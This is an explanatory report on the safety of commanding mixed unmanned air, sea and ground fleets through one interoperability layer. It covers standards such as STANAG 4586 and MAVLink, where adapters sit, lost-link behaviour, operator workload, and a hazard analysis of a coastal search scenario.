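# The safety of commanding mixed unmanned fleets through one software layer

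## What it means to command a mixed unmanned fleet through one layer

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew aboard. A person steers it by radio or gives it a task that its own software carries out. A mixed, or heterogeneous, fleet combines vehicles of different types or from different makers, and each maker normally supplies its own control software. An interoperability layer is software that connects the vehicles to the people in charge of them, so that one control system can send orders to all the vehicles and receive data from them. Armed forces want such layers partly so that fewer people can run more vehicles, and companies with unmanned survey vessels are also moving towards having one operator run several.

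Suppose one operator has to search a stretch of coast with five vehicles: two quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) from one maker, two drone boats from a second, and a ground vehicle from a third. The quadcopters search the beach and shallows from above, the boats cover the water further out, and the ground vehicle drives along the track behind the dunes.

### What runs on the vehicle, and what the operator holds

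Each of the five carries sensors, an autopilot and mission software. Some sensors help control the vehicle, such as a satellite-navigation receiver for position and gyroscopes for tilt. Others, like the camera, are payload, carried for the job. The autopilot keeps the vehicle stable and on course. Many times a second, it compares the measured position and heading with the intended ones and corrects the difference by changing motor speeds on a quadcopter or rudder and throttle on a boat.

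Mission software works above the autopilot and runs more slowly. It holds the list of waypoints, starts the next leg of the route and switches the camera on. It also usually triggers the lost-link behaviour, which is what the vehicle does by itself when it loses contact with its controller. A quadcopter may climb and fly back to its launch point, a boat may circle or cut its engine and drift, and a ground vehicle may stop. A vehicle's native control stack is the maker's software that steers, stabilises and protects it.

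The operator works at a ground control station, which can be anything from a handheld tablet to a room of screens. NAVAIR, which buys aircraft for the US Navy and Marine Corps, wants such a station to monitor a vehicle's position and status, control its movement and show how the mission is going. For this, the vehicle sends back telemetry, which is data on its position, health and status. A command and control (C2) system is broader software that people use to see the whole situation and issue orders. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* gives a commercial example, Lattice, from the American company Anduril. Lattice merges sensor data and lets operators task autonomous systems at a high level.

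### Why every maker ships its own controls

The first reason is that the radio link, the autopilot's settings and the buttons on the screen all have to match, and a maker who has tested them together can vouch for the combination. Customers also buy the aircraft and its controller together. PMA-263, the American office responsible for small naval and Marine Corps drones, treats air vehicles, sensors and ground control station as parts of one system when it approaches industry. NAVAIR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) for the United States Marine Corps*, a request for cheap drones in large numbers, requires vendors to quote a price that covers both aircraft and controller.

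Makers also benefit commercially, because a customer whose crews know one company's screens has a reason to buy from that company again. US Special Operations Command complained in a 2026 notice of "proprietary, vendor-locked software architectures", according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM planning to test new mission autonomy software for unmanned systems program*.

Government purchasing made matters worse. According to Defense Daily's *More Interoperability Needed In Unmanned Systems, Pentagon Says*, an older Pentagon study concluded that rushed wartime purchases had produced a fleet of systems that "generally do not interoperate". The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring* summarises an audit which found that the US Navy ran its unmanned programmes in separate organisations for aircraft, surface vessels and submarines. Nobody in such a structure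 is responsible for making a boat's controls similar to a drone's.

The variety is still growing. More than a dozen drones met the US Army's criteria on paper in 2026 for a single role, short-range reconnaissance by a platoon. After a fly-off, the Army kept systems from five makers to examine more closely whether they could be manufactured, according to Winkler (2026), in *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off*. The Army also runs an online storefront for drones that lists new aircraft weekly, according to U.S. Army's *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality*. This competition may well give soldiers better drones, but it also gives them more kinds of controller unless something unifies the controls.

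### Three consoles on one beach

Without a shared layer, the operator on the coast has three consoles, each with its own map, alarms and menus, and needs training on all of them. The training burden is an old complaint. US Army drone operators once qualified on a single aircraft, either the Shadow or the larger Gray Eagle, and the Army wanted a universal interface by 2016, according to DefenseMirror's *US Army Developing Universal Control Interface For Drones* (2016). *One user interface, multiple autonomous systems* (Ceder, 2026) describes service members who may still have to learn a new interface for each system, or remember several and switch between them. That account relies on Forterra, which sells a common interface, but it agrees with the earlier one.

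The lack of a shared picture is probably the more dangerous problem. Suppose a boat's radar picks up an object near the rocks. The contact appears only on the boat manufacturer's screen, so to send a quadcopter the operator has to type the coordinates into another console. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit body, calls this sort of work "swivel chair" analysis, in which a person takes in data from different systems and enters them by hand. One wrong digit in the second decimal place of the latitude sends the quadcopter at least 1.1 kilometres astray. Nobody is watching the other vehicles while the operator types.

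### Who wants one controller, and for what

By October 2026 the US Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command were all trying to obtain common controllers, according to Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems*. The Pentagon was already looking for one controller that soldiers could use for both air and ground robots in March 2021, according to a notice reposted in DEFTECH's *Soldier Robotic Controller Program* (2021).

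The Marine Corps has described what it wants in the most detail, in NAVAIR's *Unmanned Common Controller (UCC) for the United States Marine Corps* (2026). It wants one portable device to replace multiple ground control stations and control aircraft from different manufacturers, with different radio links and internal designs. Marines should be able to carry it on foot and repair it without calling the manufacturer. NAVAIR asks vendors how long a novice needs to become proficient, and whether adding another company's drone requires that company's permission. Together, these points cover most of the case for a common controller, which is that Marines would have less to carry and learn, and the Marine Corps could change suppliers more freely.

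User feedback offers some support for the claim that a common interface is easier to use. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers Train With – And Praise – Nett Warrior System of the Future* reports that soldiers who flew drones through one during winter training in Germany called it simpler than what they had, and that their leaders could watch the video live. The article is Army publicity, however, and an interface that users like can still have hidden faults.

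Ceder also reports the argument that a familiar interface would speed up the testing of new vehicles, because testers would spend less time mastering controls. That seems right about the controls, but connecting a new vehicle to an existing interface also requires new translation software, which itself needs testing.

Commercial operators have approached the subject as a question of staffing. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes an industry that has shown that unmanned surface vessels work and now wants to run many of them. The industry is moving from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several from a remote operations centre on shore. Gilissen supports this change but says that operators must understand what every vessel is doing and be able to take over any of them at any time, without being overloaded with data. Gilissen adds that a fleet needs a way to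 bring any vessel into a safe state when a sensor, radio link or control system fails.

### Two claims that need separate proof

In November 2026, the Pentagon reported progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme and spoke of a single operator directing a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). This description combines the claim that one layer can connect many types of vehicle with the claim that one person can safely direct many vehicles. The first claim is mostly about software and the second mostly about people, and either can be true while the other is false.

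On the coast, the layer might connect all five vehicles perfectly while three people share the work, one for the air, one for the water and one for the land. The first claim would hold, but nobody would have tested the second. Alternatively, one person might safely manage five identical quadcopters using their maker's own software, with no interoperability layer.

Buyers write separate requirements for controlling different types of aircraft and for controlling several aircraft at once. NAVAIR lists cross-platform interoperability and multi-aircraft control as separate items for the Marine Corps device. Shephard's *SOF Week 2023* records special operations officials making the same distinction in 2023. One said the command did not yet have a single ground station for multiple unmanned systems. Another wanted to move away from having one pilot for each MQ-9, a large armed drone. That is a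 staffing problem even in a fleet made up entirely of MQ-9s.

The Army's technical standards developed in the same way, starting with a common language for its drones and later extending it to one-to-many control. The older interface profiles, for the fleet of roughly 2006 to 2024, included common control messages based on a NATO standard, STANAG 4586. According to U.S. Army (2026), the newer profiles have a stronger procedure for handing vehicles over, which allows one station to control many vehicles at once. A message format that permits such control is not evidence that the person at the station can keep up.

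The layer can also connect to a vehicle to different degrees. An adapter is the part of the layer that translates common messages into one vehicle's native commands and translates the replies back, and it may cover only some of what the vehicle can do. NAVAIR asks vendors to state the level of control they have reached with each vehicle: payload only, control of the vehicle, mission planning, or launch and recovery. A vendor could truthfully list the drone boats as integrated even if the layer can show their camera feeds but cannot stop their engines. The operator might discover this only when a boat is heading for a swimmer, and would then have to use the maker's console to stop it.

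The Marine Corps treats the number of operators a fleet needs as an open question. NAVAIR asks how many operators it takes to control and monitor two to five camera-carrying aircraft, and how that number changes as the fleet grows. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise effectively. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to it to restore acceptable performance.

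Proving both claims separately would still leave a gap, because a mixed fleet gives the operator more to remember. Someone who can manage five quadcopters has one set of behaviours to remember. With the mixed five, the same operator must remember that a quadcopter can stop and hover, that a boat keeps moving for some distance after its engine cuts out, and that each of the three makers chose a different response to a lost link. A common display can make this harder because it draws all five as the same icon.

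The layer also introduces the risk of a common-cause failure, in which a single fault can affect all five vehicles because every order passes through the same software. With three separate consoles, a software crash on one leaves the other two working.

### Steering, supervising and tasking a fleet

How many vehicles a person can handle depends greatly on how the person directs them. In direct remote control, the operator does the steering, moving a stick left to turn a boat left. This takes nearly all of one person's attention and a radio link with little delay, so on the coast the other four vehicles would have to wait or operate on their own.

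In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and steps in when needed, while automation steers the vehicles. For example, the operator draws a search box for each vehicle, watches the telemetry and intervenes when a quadcopter's battery runs low or a boat strays towards a sandbar. Gilissen expects remote vessel operators to move gradually into this role.

In fleet-level tasking, the operator gives one order to the whole group, such as "search this coast before dark". The software layer, called an orchestrator when it does this, divides the order into tasks for individual vehicles. DIU (2026), the Pentagon unit that buys commercial technology, uses the phrase "at the fleet level" to describe what it wants from the orchestrator programme. The operator gives fewer orders but also makes fewer of the decisions. The software could send a ground vehicle down a track that the tide covers at five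 o'clock without the operator ever having looked at that track.

Vehicles can divide up tasks among themselves. Special Operations Command wants vehicles that coordinate with each other and replan locally, because an enemy can jam the link to a central controller. This makes a fleet less dependent on the layer, but vehicles may also change their tasks while the operator cannot see or stop them.

In practice a single mission mixes all of these levels of control. Dropping from a higher level to a lower one is awkward, as when an operator who has been tasking five vehicles has to steer one boat off the rocks by hand. Meanwhile, nobody is supervising the other four, so a fleet that one person can run in routine conditions may need two people when something goes wrong.

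### What kinds of evidence exist

Procurement notices and announcements show what buyers want. Evidence about safety has to come from other sources, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Design documents and standards | Which orders and reports can pass through the layer, and what remains with the vehicle? |
| Hazard analysis | How could parts that each work as designed still cause harm together? |
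| Models and simulator experiments | How does a person's performance change as vehicles are added? |
| Field exercises | Does the combination work with real radios, weather and crews? |
| Tests of AI interfaces | How often does a plain-language order become the wrong command? |
| Security studies | What could an attacker do after getting into the layer? |
| Accident reports | What has actually failed, and in what order? |
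| Civil operations | What happens over long periods of routine use, under a regulator? |

Field exercises are the easiest of these to read too much into, because people see real vehicles moving and nothing going wrong. If accidents happen at random at a steady rate, 100 hours without one rules out only rates above about three per 100 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet that averaged one accident every 50 hours would still complete a 100-hour exercise without an accident about one time in seven.

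## How the layer reaches vehicles without changing their own control software

An interoperability layer leaves steering to each vehicle's own software. The layer's adapter translates each order into one of the manufacturer's commands, so the vehicle carries it out much as if the manufacturer's console had sent it.

STANAG 4586 is a good example because its third edition sets out messages field by field. NATO wrote the standard so that allied forces could share unmanned aircraft and the information those aircraft collect. A standards retailer lists a later edition, NATO (2017), as current, so details such as message numbers may have changed. The third edition had already changed the number of the message that sets a holding pattern from 41 to 2004.

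### The common part and the vehicle's part

NATO splits the control station into a core control station, which is the same for every aircraft, and a vehicle-specific module, which serves as the adapter. The core station plans missions, shows the operator what is happening and takes the operator's orders. NATO expects the aircraft's maker to supply the module in most cases. Another interface connects the core station to wider C2 systems, so that a headquarters can assign tasks and receive images.

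The standard messages travel between the core station and the module. The third edition of the standard has more than 130 of them, in groups that cover the aircraft and its payload, radio links, weapons and faults. NATO designed the messages to be independent of aircraft type, and its list of vehicle types runs from the hand-launched Raven to the Global Hawk, a large jet.

NATO assigns the processes that the aircraft needs in real time to the module rather than the core station, because an autopilot's corrections cannot wait and the interface between the core station and the module does not guarantee a maximum delay. Some older aircraft still need a person to steer them with a stick. For these, NATO allows the stick to connect directly to the module, bypassing the standard messages.

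No common message set can cover every feature of every aircraft, so NATO lets the module send its own panels to the operator's screen, much as a website sends a page to a browser. In NATO's example, a standard warning light flashes for engine 2, the operator clicks on it, and a detailed engine display from the module appears. The core station can show this panel but cannot use the data in it. An orchestrator working from the standard messages would be unable to use the data either, so if a fault appears only in the module's panel, the orchestrator will keep giving tasks to the faulty aircraft.

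### "Hold position", step by step

Suppose the operator on the coast wants one quadcopter to stop and hover at 50 metres while a rescue helicopter crosses the beach. The core station must already have permission to command the quadcopter. To get permission, the station sends an authorisation request that identifies the vehicle and the kind of control needed, and the module grants or refuses the request. The module also reports which fields and values its vehicle supports, so the station can check in advance whether the vehicle can hover.

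The operator presses "hold position". STANAG 4586 has no single message for this, so the core station builds the order from four:

- Message 2002 gives the latitude and longitude of the point to hold.
- Message 2004 gives the pattern, which can be a hover, a circle, a racetrack or a figure of eight, along with the height and speed.
- Message 2003 determines which of the other messages supplies the height, the speed and the position.
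- Message 2001 switches the aircraft into its holding mode, which NATO calls "loiter".

Message 2003 can change where the aircraft goes. When the course setting is "manual", the aircraft holds the point in message 2002. When it is "configuration", the standard does not define where the position comes from, so whoever writes the module has to decide. Two modules could therefore comply with the standard and make the aircraft hold different points.

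Each message carries the ID numbers of its sender and recipient and a flag that marks it as requiring an acknowledgement. The station sends messages over UDP, a network protocol that does not check whether data arrives, so without the acknowledgement it could not detect a lost message.

The module now has to check that the values are within range and translate them into the units and reference points that the quadcopter's software uses. NATO expresses height in steps of two centimetres, so 50 metres becomes 2,500. A separate field records whether the height is measured from the ground, one of two air-pressure references, or a smooth mathematical model of the earth's surface, which can lie tens of metres above or below the real sea. The quadcopter's own software may measure height from its launch point, which on this coast could be the top of a dune. Copying the number without converting it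 would be a translation error of the sort that hazard analysis looks for.

The quadcopter's autopilot receives a command it already supports, perhaps "hover at this point", and carries it out by braking, tilting into the wind and adjusting the motors to stay in place. It may reject the command if the point lies outside a geofence, a boundary that the software will not let the quadcopter cross.

Several kinds of report can then come back, each confirming something different. The acknowledgement, message 17000, confirms only that a message arrived. If the module runs on a computer on the ground, it could send this before the order has crossed the radio link. An operating-mode report shows that the aircraft has switched to loiter, and another report repeats the holding pattern it is using. Only repeated position telemetry shows that it has stopped moving. A well-designed display would show "order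 received" after the acknowledgement and "holding" once the positions agree.

The third edition allows up to two seconds between the operator's input and the core station sending the holding pattern. A quadcopter flying at 10 metres a second covers 20 metres in two seconds, and the radio delay and braking add to that distance. This delay is acceptable for clearing a beach well before a helicopter arrives but far too long for dodging one, so collision avoidance has to run on the vehicle.

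The same button would have to send different native commands to the rest of the fleet. To hold position, a ground vehicle can brake, a boat has to run its engine against the current, and a small fixed-wing aircraft, if the fleet had one, would have to circle. STANAG 4586 covers only aircraft, so the boats and the ground vehicle would need a different standard or an extension of this one.

### Five levels of control

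NATO grades the connection between a station and an aircraft in five levels, by what the station can do.

| Level | What the station can do | On the coast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly, through another system | A headquarters gets the quadcopter's video from the operator's station |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | A lifeguard's tablet picks up the video |
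| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | An officer points the camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except launch and recovery | The operator orders "hold position" |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The operator lands the quadcopter |

Despite the numbering, a higher level does not include the lower ones. In the third edition, a station that flies an aircraft at level 4 cannot control the aircraft's camera unless it also holds level 3. This lets the officer point the camera while the operator flies. NATO also separates control from monitoring, so "level 4" in a brochure could mean that a station can monitor an aircraft's condition but not command it.

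An officer with level 3 who sees the quadcopter drifting towards the helicopter cannot order the quadcopter to hold, stop its engine or end its flight, because those commands require level 4 or above. Ending a flight takes two messages, one to arm the termination system and one to trigger it, which makes an accidental termination less likely.

Control of an aircraft can also pass between stations. A station keeps control until it releases the aircraft, it disconnects, or another station overrides it. The station flying the aircraft can also take back control of the camera. These rules prevent two people from steering one aircraft at once, but an operator who loses control to an override still has to notice the change.

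Level 5 is the least standardised. Launching an aircraft from a catapult has little in common with a quadcopter's take-off, so NATO provides only a few common modes, including launch, automatic landing and abandoning a landing. Everything else goes through panels or private messages that the maker defines. An operator with full control of five types of aircraft may therefore fly them all the same way but need a different landing procedure for each.

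NATO says that complying with the standard "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability, because the standard does not set the skills operators need or the procedures they should follow.

### What the other interfaces standardise

Many of the standards that appear to compete with STANAG 4586 serve different purposes. Some define commands to a vehicle, some define mission tasks, and some define how programs inside one machine exchange data.

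JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, began as a US Department of Defense project for ground robots and later became an international industry standard, according to Müller, Driessen and colleagues in *Interoperability Open Architecture of Unmanned Systems*. It covers messages within a vehicle and between vehicles and control stations. A JAUS network consists of subsystems, such as a robot or an operator's control unit. Each subsystem contains computers running programs that offer services to one another. This structure suits ground robots, which often carry equipment from several suppliers.

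MAVLink, which Lorenz Meier developed in 2009, is an open library of messages for small drones, including commands and telemetry. Two widely used autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4, usually communicate through MAVLink, so an adapter will often use it to communicate with the vehicle. Müller and colleagues warn that the protocol is vulnerable to network attacks, a weakness that matters more when a whole fleet depends on one layer.

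ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is middleware rather than an operating system. It carries data between other programs, mainly inside the robot, for example from a camera program to one that recognises obstacles. A ROS 2 bridge copies selected data into an outside format and passes incoming orders back. The European rescue project ICARUS used a similar arrangement with the original ROS, connecting its aircraft, boats and ground robots to the command system through bridges to JAUS. A bridge exposes only what its programmer chose to include, so two robots that both run ROS 2 may still need different adapters.

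The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) works at a higher level than any of these. According to AFRL's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, it grew out of an initiative for unmanned aircraft and provides messages that machines use to command each other at the mission level. A UCI message is better suited to an order such as "watch this inlet" than to "turn left ten degrees". Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*, which hosts the technical standard, describes a wider scope that includes land, sea, space and cyberspace.

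UCI does not fix how programmes encode or transmit its messages, and each programme can adopt only the messages it needs. This makes UCI easier to adopt, but two programmes can both use it and still be unable to exchange a particular order because only one has implemented the message for it.

These categories overlap somewhat. STANAG 4586 also has messages for limited autonomy, in which a station sends an aircraft a set of activities with conditions such as "after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9". The aircraft or its module reports whether it can meet each condition, and sends an update if that changes during the flight. Support for these messages is optional.

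These standards do different jobs, so one fleet may use several of them in a chain. A headquarters could send a mission task in UCI, an orchestrator could split it into orders for individual aircraft in STANAG 4586, and adapters could translate those orders into MAVLink. Each translation can lose a detail, such as a time limit or a height reference.

UCI, ROS 2 and MAVLink are clearly current in 2026. Open Arsenal describes UCI as a "living standard" that continues to change. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) counts ROS 2 and MAVLink among the prevailing software that a new design has to work with. There is less evidence that JAUS is current. Müller and colleagues describe it as an international standard, but their example of its use, ICARUS, was a research project.

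NATO was still developing STANAG 4817, a standard covering air, land and sea together, when Müller and colleagues wrote. CAMELOT, one of the European projects that have tried to fill the gap, started from existing systems. In *Unified CAMELOT Interoperability Adapters for Existing Unmanned Command and Control Systems*, Piwiński, Kłoda and colleagues (2020) propose a single message standard that would connect air, land and sea vehicles without restructuring their existing interfaces. They hope that makers will eventually build new vehicles to that standard.

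INTERACT, which the European Commission funded and the European Defence Agency managed, sets out an architecture that covers a common control station, the handover of vehicles between stations, and standard connections inside the vehicle so that crews can swap one sensor for another. Makers would have to design those connections into the vehicle, which is more work than adding an external adapter. Müller and colleagues list a demonstration of the architecture as future work, so their paper describes what such a system should contain without showing that it performs safely.

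One software layer can command different vehicles much more easily when they all share an autopilot. Gray (2015), in *Design and Implementation of a Unified Command and Control Architecture*, connected a ground vehicle, a multirotor and a fixed-wing aircraft through one architecture that did not depend on the type of vehicle. Three of the four combinations of leader and follower that Gray tested held formation, with an average position error of 0.99 metres in the best case. All three types carried a Pixhawk autopilot, each with its own settings. The test is good evidence that one command layer can direct vehicles that move in very different ways, but much weaker evidence that it can direct a fleet in which every maker has written its own control software.

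### Where the adapter sits

An adapter can run on the ground, on an extra computer aboard the vehicle, or inside the vehicle's own mission software. The third edition of NATO's standard allows the adapter module to be on the ground, in the aircraft, or split between the two. It also covers aircraft that handle the standard messages themselves.

When the adapter runs on the ground, nothing on the vehicle changes. The adapter sends the maker's own commands over the maker's radio link, so this setup is the natural choice for an old aircraft. It can also compress data to suit a slow link. But the translation depends on a ground computer, and if the vehicle flies out of range of that computer's radio, another station needs the same adapter to take over.

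An added onboard computer sits between the radio and the autopilot. Müller and colleagues describe one such design for a drone that lands on a ship. The operator's station communicates with an onboard controller, which commands the autopilot through MAVLink. Such a computer can continue a task when the radio link fails, and any station that uses the common format can command it. But it also adds weight, draws power and is one more part that can break.

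Building the adapter into the mission software avoids the extra hardware and gives the adapter access to all the data available to the maker's software, but usually only the maker can do this. This option changes the mission software even if the autopilot stays the same, so it only loosely counts as leaving the vehicle's own control software unchanged.

The choice affects the vehicle's protective functions differently:

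| Function | Adapter on the ground | Adapter on an added onboard computer | Adapter inside the mission software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Stays native | Stays native, unless the computer sends motor commands directly | Stays native, unless the new code slows a processor that the autopilot shares |
| Geofence | Stays native if the adapter uses the maker's ordinary commands | Stays native for ordinary commands, though lower-level ones may skip the check | May need new tests if the mission software does the checking |
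| Collision avoidance | Stays native in the modes where the maker provides it | Same, but the computer may select a mode that lacks it | May need new tests if it shares code with the adapter |
| Lost-link behaviour | Stays native and starts when the radio link fails | May not start if the autopilot takes the onboard computer's messages for a working link | Needs new tests, because mission software usually triggers it |

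Lost-link behaviour deserves the most attention. An autopilot may monitor its link by checking whether messages keep arriving. If an onboard computer keeps sending them after the radio fails, the autopilot will not detect the loss and fly home. If the adapter is on the ground, it can crash while the radio stays up, and the vehicle then continues with its last order because its link appears healthy. In both designs, engineers have to decide which connection the vehicle monitors and test what happens when each part of the chain fails separately.

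NATO treats lost-link behaviour as specific to each vehicle, but the operator chooses before the flight what the aircraft should do if it loses its link, for example by setting a recovery route. Some of these plans prioritise finishing the mission, and others prioritise getting the aircraft back. A common planning screen therefore has to show the choices each vehicle offers. A single box marked "return home if link lost" would be misleading for a boat that can only cut its engine and drift.

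### Forty links or thirteen adapters

A common format saves money by reducing the number of connections that have to be built. Suppose an armed force has 5 control systems and 8 types of vehicle. Connecting every control system directly to every vehicle type takes 5 × 8 = 40 separate links. With a common format, each control system and each vehicle type needs only one adapter, for a total of 5 + 8 = 13.

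The difference grows with the fleet. A ninth type of vehicle needs five new links under the direct method and one adapter under the common format. In general, for *m* control systems and *n* vehicle types, the direct method needs *m* × *n* links and the common format needs *m* + *n* adapters. The common format needs fewer pieces whenever (*m* − 1) × (*n* − 1) is greater than 1.

For a small fleet, a common format can take more work to set up than direct links. The operator on the coast, with one control system and vehicles from three makers, would need three pieces of software for direct links and four for a common format. A force in that position may still want the common format because it would make it easier to add a second control system or change supplier later.

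The arithmetic also counts only pieces of software, not the tests they need. Thirteen adapters still produce 40 combinations of control system and vehicle. One control system might draw a holding pattern in a way that one adapter translates incorrectly, even though both pass their own checks. NATO's third edition acknowledges that when a new aircraft joins, its module may have to be integrated and validated in each existing control station. A ninth vehicle type could therefore require five rounds of integration and validation.

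Where the adapter sits can reduce this. If the new aircraft handles the standard messages on board and uses NATO's standard radio link, the ground stations need no new module. Conformance testing can then check each side against the standard, so tests of the whole combination find fewer unexpected problems.

Kutta, an American company, advertises in *STANAG 4586 Interoperability* that it has built more than 30 vehicle-specific modules. This suggests that building them has become fairly routine for experienced engineers. However, the figure is the company's own and does not show how much each module covers.

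### The case for leaving the maker's software alone

The best reason to leave a vehicle's control software unchanged is that the maker has already tested its safety functions. A maker may have spent years tuning how a quadcopter recovers from a gust or how a boat responds to a failed sensor. If the layer sends only commands that the maker's console could have sent, the autopilot receives no new kind of input. Engineers can then concentrate their tests on the adapter, which is much smaller than the autopilot and does a simpler job.

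This design also limits the damage when the layer fails. If the shared software crashes, each of the five vehicles on the coast can stay stable and, if it detects the loss, follow its own lost-link plan. If the shared layer did the steering, the same crash would lose all five vehicles.

A maker who writes the adapter can connect a vehicle to a common system without sharing its autopilot's source code, and can keep improving the autopilot as long as the adapter still works with it. Owners of older vehicles also benefit. NATO describes the vehicle-specific module as a way for existing systems to meet the standard with little change to the aircraft. Without that option, a force would have to replace its existing fleet before it could command its vehicles through one layer.

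I find the argument about testing persuasive only up to a point.

The maker tested the vehicle together with its own console, and some of the protection may have been in the console. It might have rejected a waypoint beyond the battery's range, or required confirmation before stopping an engine in flight. A common station that replaces the console loses those checks unless somebody rebuilds them, so whoever writes the adapter needs a list of everything the old console did, including the things its designers never thought of as safety functions. NATO's module can help with the rebuilding because it stores the vehicle's performance limits and supplies them to the core station.

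When the layer leaves a vehicle's control software unchanged, the faults in that software remain. Borghoff and colleagues argue that purely digital control is fragile when an enemy can jam, deceive or break into it. In their design, software agents turn a mission order into instructions for each vehicle but may not make their own mission decisions. A separate analogue circuit between the vehicle's controller and its motors can limit thrust, react to a dangerous tilt or a nearby obstacle, and cut the power if a part overheats. Each of these safeguards can intervene independently of the others and of the software.

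This would protect against errors in both the shared layer and the maker's own code. However, it requires a new circuit board in every vehicle, which loses much of the convenience of an adapter. The right reaction also depends on the vehicle. Cutting the motors will usually make a ground vehicle safe, but it will make a quadcopter fall, which is dangerous above a crowded beach. Borghoff and colleagues illustrate the design with a coastal-surveillance scenario, but a buyer would still need trials on each type of vehicle to set the limits.

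Whether the protection is in hardware or in the maker's software, it will sometimes overrule the fleet's orders. Borghoff and colleagues accept this and design their coordination software to tolerate vehicles that depart from the plan for a while. The operator also needs to know when this happens. A drone boat may correctly override "hold position" because it is drifting towards rocks, but without a translated report of the override, the operator will see only that the boat isn't following the order.

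## What hazard analysis finds at the interface

A drone boat can also run onto rocks while following a "hold position" command. If its software interprets "hold" as "switch off the motors", the current can carry the boat onto the rocks even though the boat behaves as its manual describes and the adapter sends what its programmer intended. Testing each part against its own specification would not reveal the problem.

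### Accidents in which no part fails

Engineers have traditionally estimated safety by combining the failure rates of individual components. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this misses accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts do not suit each other. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on Washington State's ferries travel with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove them.

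Leveson and Thomas teach system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls what, and which reports come back. They ask when each order in the diagram would be unsafe, then work out how each unsafe situation could arise.

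Most orders, such as "hold position", are unsafe only in certain situations. Analysts use STPA to look for four ways an order can become unsafe. The table shows these for a quadcopter on the coast while the rescue helicopter crosses the beach.

| How "hold position" can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not give the order | The quadcopter carries on searching and flies into the helicopter's path |
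| The operator gives the order | The quadcopter is already in the helicopter's path, and the order keeps it there |
| The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The quadcopter stops two seconds late, in the path instead of short of it |
| The hold ends too soon or lasts too long | The quadcopter resumes its search before the helicopter has gone, or hovers until its battery cannot get it home |

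*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar table for an operator who approves plans that software proposes for several drones. The last row of that table is empty because an approval takes only a moment. A hold continues over time, so all four rows apply to it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides the causes of bad outcomes into reasons why a controller gives an unsafe order and reasons why a vehicle does not properly receive or carry out a safe one. An adapter can contribute to both. It can corrupt a safe order on its way to the vehicle, or give the operator false information that leads to an unsafe order.

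### One word, several manoeuvres

The documentation for MAVSDK, a programming library for sending MAVLink commands to vehicles, describes the function "hold" as a command to hold position, also known as "loiter". In the thread *Boat*, a developer posting as rtcsl described trying the separate Hold and Loiter modes on a boat running ArduPilot's software for ground vehicles. When someone moved the boat out of position, the motors started in Loiter but stayed off in Hold. Someone replied that Hold dates from wheeled vehicles, which stay where they are when their motors stop.

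In *How to set a boat to loiter*, a reply to the same question warned that developers had designed and tested the library's modes with PX4 and drones, so they probably would not work properly with boats, and suggested sending the MAVLink command directly. This may work for one boat, but it gives up the common function that made the library useful for a mixed fleet.

According to ArduPilot's *Loiter Mode*, even a boat in the right mode drifts freely within a set radius. Once outside, it drives back at half a metre a second for every metre between it and the edge of the circle, up to a speed limit. A boat six metres outside could therefore return at three metres a second. A swimmer who has seen it drifting with its motors off might not expect it to move that fast.

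According to PX4's *Hold Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, a fixed-wing aircraft told to hold will circle, but it climbs first if it is below a minimum height. An operator who sends "hold" to keep a low aircraft out of the helicopter's way could therefore make it climb towards the helicopter.

These sources show that the mismatch exists in widely used software and that a programmer writing an adapter could easily miss it, though none of them describes an accident.

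### Heights, positions and missing limits

MAVLink has two main message types for commands. One has a field for the reference frame, which specifies what a position or height is measured from. The other does not, and MAVLink's *Command Protocol* warns that its frame is "arbitrary, and cannot be predicted". The document recommends the first type for positions and says vehicle software should reject any frame it does not support.

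The operator's display can also hide a wrong height reference. If the quadcopter took off from a dune 15 metres above the beach and the adapter passes on an order for 50 metres unchanged, the quadcopter hovers 65 metres above the beach. If the adapter also copies the height in the telemetry without converting it, the operator's screen shows 50 metres. Comparing the order with the display would not reveal the error, so a test needs an independent measurement of height.

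Horizontal references can be wrong too. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a light show in Orlando in December 2024 at which several drones lost control and one seriously injured a child. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that a file of final flight data never reached the drones. Investigators also found that the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the geofence too close to the crowd. A rotation of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The drones were all one model, so the accident is not evidence against mixed fleets, but an adapter that converts between coordinate systems could introduce the same error.

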